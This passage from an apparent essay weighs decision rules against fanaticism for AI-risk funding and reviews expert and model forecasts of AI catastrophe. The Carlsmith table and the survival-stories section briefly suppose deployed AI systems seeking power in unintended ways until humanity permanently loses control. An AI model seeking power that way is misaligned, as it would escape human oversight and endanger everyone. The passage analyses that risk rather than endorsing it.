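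### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. According to Thorstad, the Marquis de Condorcet put the threshold at around 1 in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel at 1 in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues against fanaticism in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), chose 5 × 10^-16, or 1 in 2 quadrillion.

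A person using Condorcet's threshold would not refuse the devil until the 11,508th trade, one using Borel's until the 13,809th, and one using Monton's until the 35,215th. By then, each would have exchanged a certain year of life for a ticket that almost certainly won't work.

Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over a long enough series of independent gambles, but a person lives only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect to win a gamble with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because very many people make decisions that affect the world, and their unlikely gambles can average out. That reply is less convincing for extinction. People working to prevent the same catastrophe are all betting on one event, so their successes and failures are not independent.

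The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that any decision rule for people must allow a margin of error, because they have limited time and can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision. Since they may ignore outcomes with zero probability, he concludes, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability slightly above zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore probabilities below some threshold, they may ignore those below twice that threshold, then three times, until they may ignore everything. Smith's preferred version lets the threshold vary with the decision. The threshold can then always lie below the probability of the least likely of a finite set of outcomes, in which case the rule doesn't rule out fanaticism.

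A more basic problem is that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Someone could describe a 1% risk of AI catastrophe as 2,000 scenarios with different dates and causes, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance. Condorcet's threshold would then exclude all of them, and so the whole 1% risk would be ignored. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) argues that no rule for ignoring improbable states can avoid this problem.

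Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix called tail discounting. It ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, such as the worst and best millionth of the probability, except to break ties. Describing the outcomes in more detail then makes no difference. But a chance of saving 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold is still no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above the threshold, of saving one life. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind leads either to fanatical verdicts itself or to circular preferences.

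The philosopher Petra Kosonen, who surveys possible solutions in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, has shown that ignoring small probabilities also exposes people to money pumps, series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave them worse off. Suppose you use Borel's threshold and hold a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a gamble that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion lives. The total chance is one in ten million, so you ignore it. You would pay a dollar to swap your ticket for one with the same chance of winning a prize that is certain to save 1,000 lives. But if the new ticket wins, the original gamble now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which you don't ignore, so you pay another dollar to swap the prize for the gamble. You have paid two dollars for a gamble that your first ticket would have won anyway. You can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to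 it, but then you have to turn down a trade that the rule recommends at the time.

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable probability threshold would exclude AI safety work. A cyclist runs a one in a million risk of dying every 35 miles, and nobody calls wearing a helmet fanatical. Their figure for the chance that spending $1 billion averts a catastrophe is one in 100,000, which is ten times higher. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts the point about helmets but denies that it justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of an enormous payoff. Because a helmet is cheap, the comparison shows that such chances can matter without showing how much to give up for them.

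Thorstad objects that the best argument for AI safety also relies on uncertain claims about ethics and the far future, which together could push the probability below even Monton's threshold. If the probability starts at one in 100,000, these claims would need a joint probability below one in 20 billion to do so. Claims about the most extravagant futures could be that improbable, but the objection doesn't affect an argument that counts only people alive today.

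### Limiting how much an outcome can be worth

Another way to stop the devil is to use a bounded utility function, so that more years, or more lives, eventually add almost nothing. A simple example gives n years of life a utility of:

u(n) = n / (n + 100)

With this function, 100 years has half the maximum utility, and every number of years has a utility below 1. Someone who uses it accepts five trades and then stops, with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. The sixth trade would raise the utility of the prize by less than 0.1%, which isn't enough to make up for the lower chance of getting it. Of all the rules, this one probably gives the most sensible response to the devil.

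Bounded utility is harder to defend for other people's lives. If one more life matters less when many others exist, the right choice can depend on people nobody can help. Wilkinson, following an old argument in population ethics, objects that you might then have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today.

The running example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the utility of n lives is n / (n + 10 billion), and compare two uses of $1 billion. Bednets would save 250,000 lives for certain, at $4,000 each. AI safety work would have a one in 100,000 chance of securing 10^14 future lives. If the count starts from zero, the AI safety work is worth as much as saving 100,000 lives for certain, which is less than the bednets would save. If the count includes the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived, the same work is worth about 1.1 million lives saved for certain,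 which is more than the bednets would save.

Bounded utility can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a society whose history seems to have been so good that the world is already close to maximum utility. Helping everyone alive would then add almost nothing. An act that helps only a few people, and only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true, could have a higher expected utility.

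### Weighting probabilities by attitude to risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility changes the probabilities instead. It gives an outcome x the following weight, where r is a function that represents a person's attitude to risk:

weight of x = r(probability of x or better) − r(probability of better than x)

The function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(p) = p, the weights are ordinary probabilities. If r(p) = p², worse outcomes get more weight, and a 50% chance of a prize counts for only 25% of its utility.

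If r(p) = p², Buchak's theory treats a one in 100,000 chance as one in ten billion. But this discount doesn't grow with the prize, so a large enough prize outweighs it. Each of the devil's trades multiplies the value of the ticket by 10 × 0.999², or nearly ten, so a person who weights probabilities this way accepts all 50,000. Buchak's theory avoids fanaticism only if utility is bounded or r is zero for small probabilities, and it then has the same problems as those solutions.

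### Stochastic dominance

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a much less demanding rule, which forbids only stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

If we compare only the lives each option would save, neither bednets nor the long shot dominates the other, because bednets are more likely to save at least one life and the long shot is more likely to save a trillion. But the total value of the world also depends on things nobody can influence, such as how many inhabited planets there are. Bednets determine whether the world reaches a given level of total value only if everything else leaves it short by fewer than 250,000 lives. The long shot works only once in 100,000 times, but it can make up a vast range of shortfalls. If these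 outside factors are uncertain enough, the long shot gives the world a better chance of reaching any given level.

Wilkinson gives a sufficient condition for this when the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If the prize is large enough, it is enough for the curve's scale to be at least the certain gain divided by the probability of the long shot. Here that is 250,000 lives divided by one in 100,000, or 25 billion lives. At that scale, half the probability lies within 25 billion lives of the curve's center. A smaller donation leaves this threshold unchanged because it reduces the certain gain and the probability in the same proportion. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that a rational person's uncertainty about distant planets is wide enough for many long shots with a chance of at least one in a billion, and probably for much less likely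 ones.

Wilkinson uses this result to argue against everyone who rejects fanaticism. If your uncertainty about the Bronze Age civilization of the Indus Valley has the right probability distribution, stochastic dominance requires you to take the long shot. Yet you know that if you spent years learning exactly what happened there, you would reject the long shot whatever you found. It seems irrational to make a choice that you know you would abandon if you knew more.

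A good reply is that the long shot can dominate only if there is no limit to how bad the background might be. If there were a worst case, bednets would guarantee a result at least 250,000 lives better than that, and the long shot wouldn't. Nobody's uncertainty about the Indus Valley is unlimited, and Wilkinson concedes that people may know enough about the past to avoid the problem.

Fanatics also face much the same inconsistency. Suppose you hold a gamble that is better than any of its possible results, and someone offers you an identical one. Whatever prize you win, you will then prefer the other gamble to it, even though the two gambles were equally good beforehand. Jeffrey Sanford Russell has also argued that the general principle behind Wilkinson's objection is inconsistent with fanaticism.

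### What the rules imply for a 1% risk

The table applies four of the rules to the difference an action makes compared with doing nothing. The last two columns give the number of lives saved for certain that would be equally good under each rule. For comparison, $1 billion of bednets saves 250,000 lives. The bounded rule uses the two utility functions above, with the count of lives starting from zero.

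| Rule | Devil's trades accepted | Removing a 1% risk to the 8.2 billion people alive | A 1 in 100,000 chance of securing 10^14 lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | all 50,000 | 82 million | 1 billion |
| Ignoring chances below one in a million | 13,808 | 82 million | 1 billion |
| Bounded utility | 5 | 45 million | 100,000 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | all 50,000 | 820,000 | 10,000 |

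All four rules give great weight to removing a 1% risk. Tarsney's rule can even require a society to remove the risk rather than save a million lives for certain, if the society's background uncertainty has a scale of at least 100 million lives. The rules disagree much more about the long shot. Bounded utility and risk weighting both rank it below bednets, while a one in a million threshold does not discount it.

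The results also depend on whether the rule applies to the difference an action makes or to how the world might turn out. Suppose a society can lower a 1% risk of catastrophe to 0.999%. The difference is only one in 100,000, but the catastrophe's probability is far above any of the thresholds before and after. A rule that ignores only unlikely states of the world therefore counts the reduction in full. Risk weighting makes the reduction more valuable. With r(p) = p², a 1% risk of losing everything lowers the value of the world by 1.99%, so a risk-averse society should value removing it about twice as much as expected value implies.

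Judging by the state of the world seems more natural for a government responsible for everyone's safety, while a donor who cares whether their own money achieved anything will judge by the difference it made. The donor can be right that their gift will probably achieve nothing, but the risk itself could still be large.

### How risk aversion changes the comparison with global health

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares charitable causes, modelled this distinction in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023). It considered hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk in general, not AI risk alone. "Risky" projects had a higher expected value than "conservative" ones, but they were less likely to have any effect, and their effect was less certain to be good. Rethink Priorities also varied how long the benefits would last.

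The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Strongly averse to uncertainty about the effect on risk | Averse to the worst states of the world | The same, and strongly averse to uncertain odds |
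| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky, benefits last 10,000 to 100,000 years | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, same period | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, benefits last 100 to 1,000 years | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, same period | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no risk aversion, all four existential risk projects in this model beat the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. For someone moderately averse to making no difference or causing harm, all four are worse than doing nothing. Someone might have to choose between saving ten people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. An expected-value maximizer would accept any chance above 1%. Even someone who insists on at least 3% is risk averse enough to reject all four projects.

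The negative scores come from the possibility that a project backfires. A project that could only help or do nothing might score close to zero, but not below it. The model therefore gives more reason to avoid poorly understood projects than to avoid small probabilities as such. The conservative projects also support this conclusion, since their scores stay positive under every kind of aversion in the table except the one about making a difference.

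Rethink Priorities says many of the inputs are guesses, and the model leaves out diminishing returns. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series that includes this work, describes it as inconclusive on whether existential risk should be the top priority.

### Uncertainty about which rule is right

Nobody has a decisive argument for one of these rules, and some people think this uncertainty favors the fanatic. Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who writes that anyone unsure about fanaticism "should mostly behave as a fanatic". Beckstead and Thomas give a more careful version. Suppose each theory you find possible ranks options by expected utility, and so do you. Suppose you also prefer one option to another whenever some of these theories favor it and none disagrees. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

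u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Every weight is above zero, so if even one of the theories has no upper limit on utility, the sum has none either, and you have to be a fanatic too.

For example, if someone gives 99.9% of the weight to a theory whose utility never exceeds 1, and 0.1% to a theory that counts every 10 billion lives as 1 unit of utility, a one in 100,000 chance of 10^24 lives adds a million to the weighted sum through the second theory, while the first can never add as much as 1.

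But this argument uses expected utility to settle a dispute about whether to use expected utility. Someone who doubts that tiny probabilities should dominate a choice between charities has the same reason to doubt that an unlikely theory should dominate a choice between theories. One alternative, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory you find most likely. It has the real drawback of ignoring how much is at stake according to the other theories, but it isn't fanatical.

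Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, treats the result as a reason to reject this way of handling moral uncertainty. Defenders of the approach had replied that they could borrow whatever solution works for ordinary uncertainty. Baker answers that bounded utility is harder to borrow, because you can limit your own utility without being able to limit every moral theory you consider possible, and some plausible theories have no limit.

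Thorstad's complaint about unsupported 1% probabilities applies here too, since the joint probability shrinks quickly when an argument relies on several of them. Six independent claims at 1% each have a joint probability of one in a trillion. A fanatic can always offset this by imagining a larger future, as the mugger does.

### Rules that funders use

Funders have mostly dealt with this problem by limiting how much influence any one argument can have. In a 2014 GiveWell post, Karnofsky contrasted "sequence thinking", which multiplies all the considerations together in one model, with "cluster thinking", which compares the decisions implied by several perspectives and gives less weight to the less robust ones. Cluster thinking limits the influence of an uncertain perspective, even if it includes a number large enough to outweigh everything else in a single model. Karnofsky thought sequence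 thinking was valuable for generating ideas and clarifying disagreements, but preferred cluster thinking for final decisions.

Cluster thinking justifies refusing the mugger without a probability threshold. The promise of astronomical value is one weak perspective, and experience with strangers who make such promises is a much stronger one. The implications for AI risk are less clear, because they depend on which perspectives people include and how robust they think each one is. Two careful cluster thinkers could therefore disagree about AI risk without being able to identify exactly why.

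In 2016, Open Philanthropy adopted a related policy called worldview diversification, which Karnofsky also explained. Under this policy, a funder puts substantial resources behind each worldview, or set of basic beliefs, that it finds highly plausible. One worldview might give great weight to future generations, another to people alive today, and a third to animals. This makes sense partly because the best opportunities within each worldview run out as spending grows. The policy also keeps one worldview from receiving the whole budget just because more would be at stake if it were true.

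Rethink Priorities still calculates expected value, but it now also compares its options under other decision rules, including risk-weighted utility, and looks for options that do well under several rules. In May 2026 it launched a fund that explicitly uses this approach. Rethink Priorities estimates each fund's effects over six time periods and under eight attitudes to risk, then combines assessments based on 14 worldviews to divide the money among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

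Rethink Priorities explained, in reply to a question about the fund, that the model gives funds for catastrophic risks very large scores if effects more than 500 years away get any weight meaningfully above zero. Some of the 14 worldviews give those effects no weight, so the effects don't decide the whole allocation. But the division into worldviews raises a problem much like the one for thresholds. If each worldview gets an equal share of the budget, a funder that splits concern for future generations into three worldviews gives it three shares instead of one. Setting each worldview's share by the funder's degree of belief in it avoids this, as long as splitting a worldview also splits the belief in it.

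## How large the estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe are

Almost any proposed decision rule favors removing a 1% risk to everyone alive, so it matters whether the baseline risk is anywhere near 1%. The clearest recent figures come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 339 experts, from industry, academia and elsewhere, make precise forecasts about AI every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

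Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The first two rows of the table give the median expert's answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The last row gives an estimate from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) that doesn't depend on an assumption about the speed of progress.

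| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. An expected-value estimate needs the 5% figure unless its author is confident that progress will be rapid, though people often quote the 10% figure. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's next wave, which was about the benefits of AI and so doesn't update these numbers.

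The experts thought smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 2% for the catastrophe. Forecasters disagreed about how easily a smaller disaster could lead to the catastrophe, and some expected early disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

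The panel's median estimate is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population, which could fall short of extinction. A tenth of today's population is 820 million people, so this estimate implies at least 41 million expected deaths. Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figure, the 0.1% chance of losing everyone in the running example, implies 8.2 million. The panel's median therefore implies a larger expected loss among people now alive.

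### Other groups and other events

The estimates in the next table range from 0.38% to 25%, partly because the groups disagree about AI and partly because they answered different questions.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 5% |
| 30 AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Same | 12% |
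| 88 superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Same | 2.13% |
| 29 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Same | 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |

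The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts) and experts worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. Hadshar, who summarized the AI forecasts with the institute, reports estimates for both catastrophe and extinction, and the two differ a lot. The AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely. If the same ratios applied to LEAP's 5%, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 1%. This conversion is rough because different people made the two sets of forecasts.

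The superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear weapons also depends on the outcome being forecast. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). But they put extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%, a fifth of their figure for AI. They evidently expected most nuclear wars to leave many survivors, and thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to kill everyone.

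Superforecasters and experts disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be, as well as how soon it would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to assume that by 2070 there would be AI that could replace human labor cheaply or change the world to a similar degree. The median superforecaster's probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the gap from a factor of nine to a factor of six. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds during the tournament, although it paid them for persuading others.

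The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, so the median for a mixed group mostly reflects how many of each kind the organizers recruited. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That may be one reason the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 while LEAP's experts gave 5%, even though AI became far more capable in between.

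### People who work on AI safety

The highest median in the table comes from the group most strongly selected for concern about the risk. The 59 respondents were attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk, and people who think the danger is negligible rarely work on it or receive such invitations. The respondents still disagreed widely. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, the lowest was 5%, and nine were 70% or more.

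The survey question also covered more than deaths. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, which might not make the future bad. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people alive would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. If the survey's entire 25% came from AI takeover, his guess would put the chance of extinction at about 6%. The survey is good evidence that leaders in the field don't rely on tiny baseline risks, but weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

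Public statements by well-known individuals are even harder to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute has since reported this as a 25% chance of extinction, which is a much stronger claim.

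### AI researchers more broadly

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers, most of whom don't specialize in safety. It invited people who had published at major AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those it reached. The survey asked about the chance of extinction or something similar in several wordings. The median answer was 5% for every wording except one, which had a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

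For the wording in the table, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes both figures and compares them with answers from the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. People who chose to attend an event about AI and extinction were presumably more worried than most AI researchers, and the organizers had also changed the question's wording.

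In June and July 2024, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports that 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk and another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems share human values and stay under human control. Malicious use was mentioned most often, in 10.6% of answers, ahead of misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Of the researchers surveyed, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or balance them.

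O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that extinction gets too much attention. It is evidence that few researchers think about extinction first. But it doesn't contradict the 5% median, because someone can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Someone can also name extinction as their main worry while thinking it very unlikely. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment, at about 5% compared with 1% of those who didn't.

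Other surveys ask what people think should happen. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could support a slowdown whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, so these results can't be used in an expected-value estimate.

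### Forecasts by AI models

On September 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models to estimate the probability of nearly the same catastrophe it had asked the LEAP experts about. Their median estimates were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The estimates for 2050 and 2100 were two to three times the experts' figures. The models' estimates also varied, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

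*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The models' overall answer was twice the researchers' median. Models learn from text that includes people's estimates of AI risk, so their answers may partly repeat those estimates, and it would be a mistake to count them as 241 further opinions.

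### Estimates built from steps

Some people break the catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps, instead of asking for one number. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. The report's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
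| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still seem worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
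| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and later raised it to more than 10%. A reader who disagrees can see which premise to dispute. For example, raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80% doubles the estimate.

Critics of this method object that almost any claim looks unlikely once someone splits it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the example shows how the method can mislead. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his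 chances at the fifth should be higher than 50%.

People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%. Six steps have to average 89% for their product to reach 50%. Anyone who thinks 60% or 70% is a suitably cautious answer to each question will get a product between 5% and 12%, whatever the questions are about. The list can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's premises don't cover a person who uses AI to design a pathogen, so even perfect answers to all six would give an estimate that is too low for AI catastrophe as a whole.

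Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if every conditional probability is right, however many steps there are. If a 5% claim is split into 12 steps instead of six, the steps should average 78% instead of 61%. Conditioning correctly can also lower the probability of a later step. If AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage, governments might act, which is a reason to think the fifth premise is less likely. The objection is a good reason to check whether each step takes the earlier ones into account, but it doesn't show that 5% is too low.

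In a 2025 paper called *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the other side and ask what would have to go right. They describe four ways for humanity to survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Catastrophe requires all four to fail:

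P(catastrophe) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

Here s₁ is the chance that the first story comes true, s₂ is the chance that the second comes true if the first doesn't, and so on. If each of these chances is 50%, the probability of catastrophe is about 6%. At 20% each it is 41%, and at 10% each it is 66%.

The survival-story estimate uses the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's, since both multiply the chances that nothing prevents the catastrophe, but people have to defend different claims. The same person could easily give each of Carlsmith's steps a moderate probability, which produces a low risk, and also doubt each survival story, which produces a high one. It seems better to work through the problem both ways and find out why the answers differ than to trust either.

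### Uncertainty about each step

A 2022 essay questioned the use of a single number for each step. It was written for a prize from the Future Fund, a charitable fund that had invited people to change its views on AI risk. The essay took survey estimates for steps like Carlsmith's and combined them at random to produce many possible levels of risk. About a third of these were below 1%, and 7.6% were above 35%. The essay summarized them with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to a few very high values, and got a risk of about 1.6%. The ordinary average was 9.65%.

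A reader who worked at the FTX Foundation objected that only the ordinary average gives fair betting odds. Suppose you are equally likely to be playing a game you win 1% of the time or one you win 49% of the time. Your chance of winning is 25%, but the essay's method gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average, but someone using the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 and turn it down.

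The essay's method is reasonable for combining forecasts from several people, where one extreme answer can distort an ordinary average. But once someone has settled on how likely each level of risk is, an expected-value estimate needs the ordinary average. With the essay's own inputs, that average puts the baseline risk at almost 10%, not 1.6%. The author cared more about the spread of possible risk levels than about either figure, and argued that funders should plan differently if the danger is concentrated in a minority of possible worlds. That is right if researchers can find out which world we are in, or if some projects help only in the dangerous ones.

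### Comparison with everyday risks

Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* sets a one-in-a-million threshold for Pascal's mugging, which can be compared with the estimated probabilities of AI catastrophe. Lewis estimates that crossing a road in the UK without looking carries about an eight in a million chance of injury. Doing so once a day for 80 years would carry roughly a one in five chance of injury, so looking is worthwhile even though it almost never matters on a given day. Engineers and inspectors take similar care over buildings, which collapse perhaps once in a million years of use.

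LEAP's estimate of 5% by 2100 is 50,000 times Lewis's threshold. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, it is about one in 1,400 per year. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction, or about one in 260, is several thousand times the risk from an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, but adds that AI researchers sometimes use a figure like 10% to express enormous uncertainty.

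The median answer of every group in the table therefore supports Price's reply that the probabilities are "very far from tiny" for the baseline risk this century. The reply answers critics who assume that people worried about AI multiply a tiny chance of catastrophe by a huge number of lives. It is weaker for extinction in the near future. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. Price also reports only what people believe, not how good their evidence is.

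A baseline risk can also be far from tiny and still too low to make AI safety the best use of money. In the running example, $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. If only people now alive count, this spending saves lives as cheaply as bednets, at $4,000 a life, when the risk of extinction is about 0.3%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is just above that level and gives about $3,200 a life. The skeptics' 0.12% gives about $10,000 a life if "existential catastrophe" in their estimate means extinction, and a skeptic would then have an ordinary reason to prefer bednets. Lewis makes the same point about risks of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, where a lower probability makes the work less promising but doesn't make the argument for it a Pascal's mugging.

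## Whether these probabilities rest on evidence

Citing a baseline risk of 5% rebuts the charge of Pascal's mugging only if there is good reason to believe that figure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that there isn't. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they call estimates of extinction risk from AI guesses and say that governments should not base policy on them. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful.

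According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic in three ways, one of which is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. Extinction caused by AI has no such reference class. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

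A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. With AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the resulting estimate has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

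That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that the estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph. Those figures differ by at least a factor of 100, even after the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models and a lot of ordinary speculation about what a superintelligent AI might do.

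Even a large dataset may not give a reliable probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the probability could be 1,000 times lower.

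The lack of a reference class is also a problem for people who think the risk is tiny. A skeptical prior has to come from some set of past cases, and if no past cases resemble AI, one in a million is no better supported than 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be right in politics, but it doesn't help a donor estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

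### What a track record could reveal

Forecasters who can't explain their estimates might still deserve trust if they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting AI extinction, and that the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize people who overestimate small risks.

They illustrate the second objection with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never reports a probability below 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, but it takes a very long record to show it.

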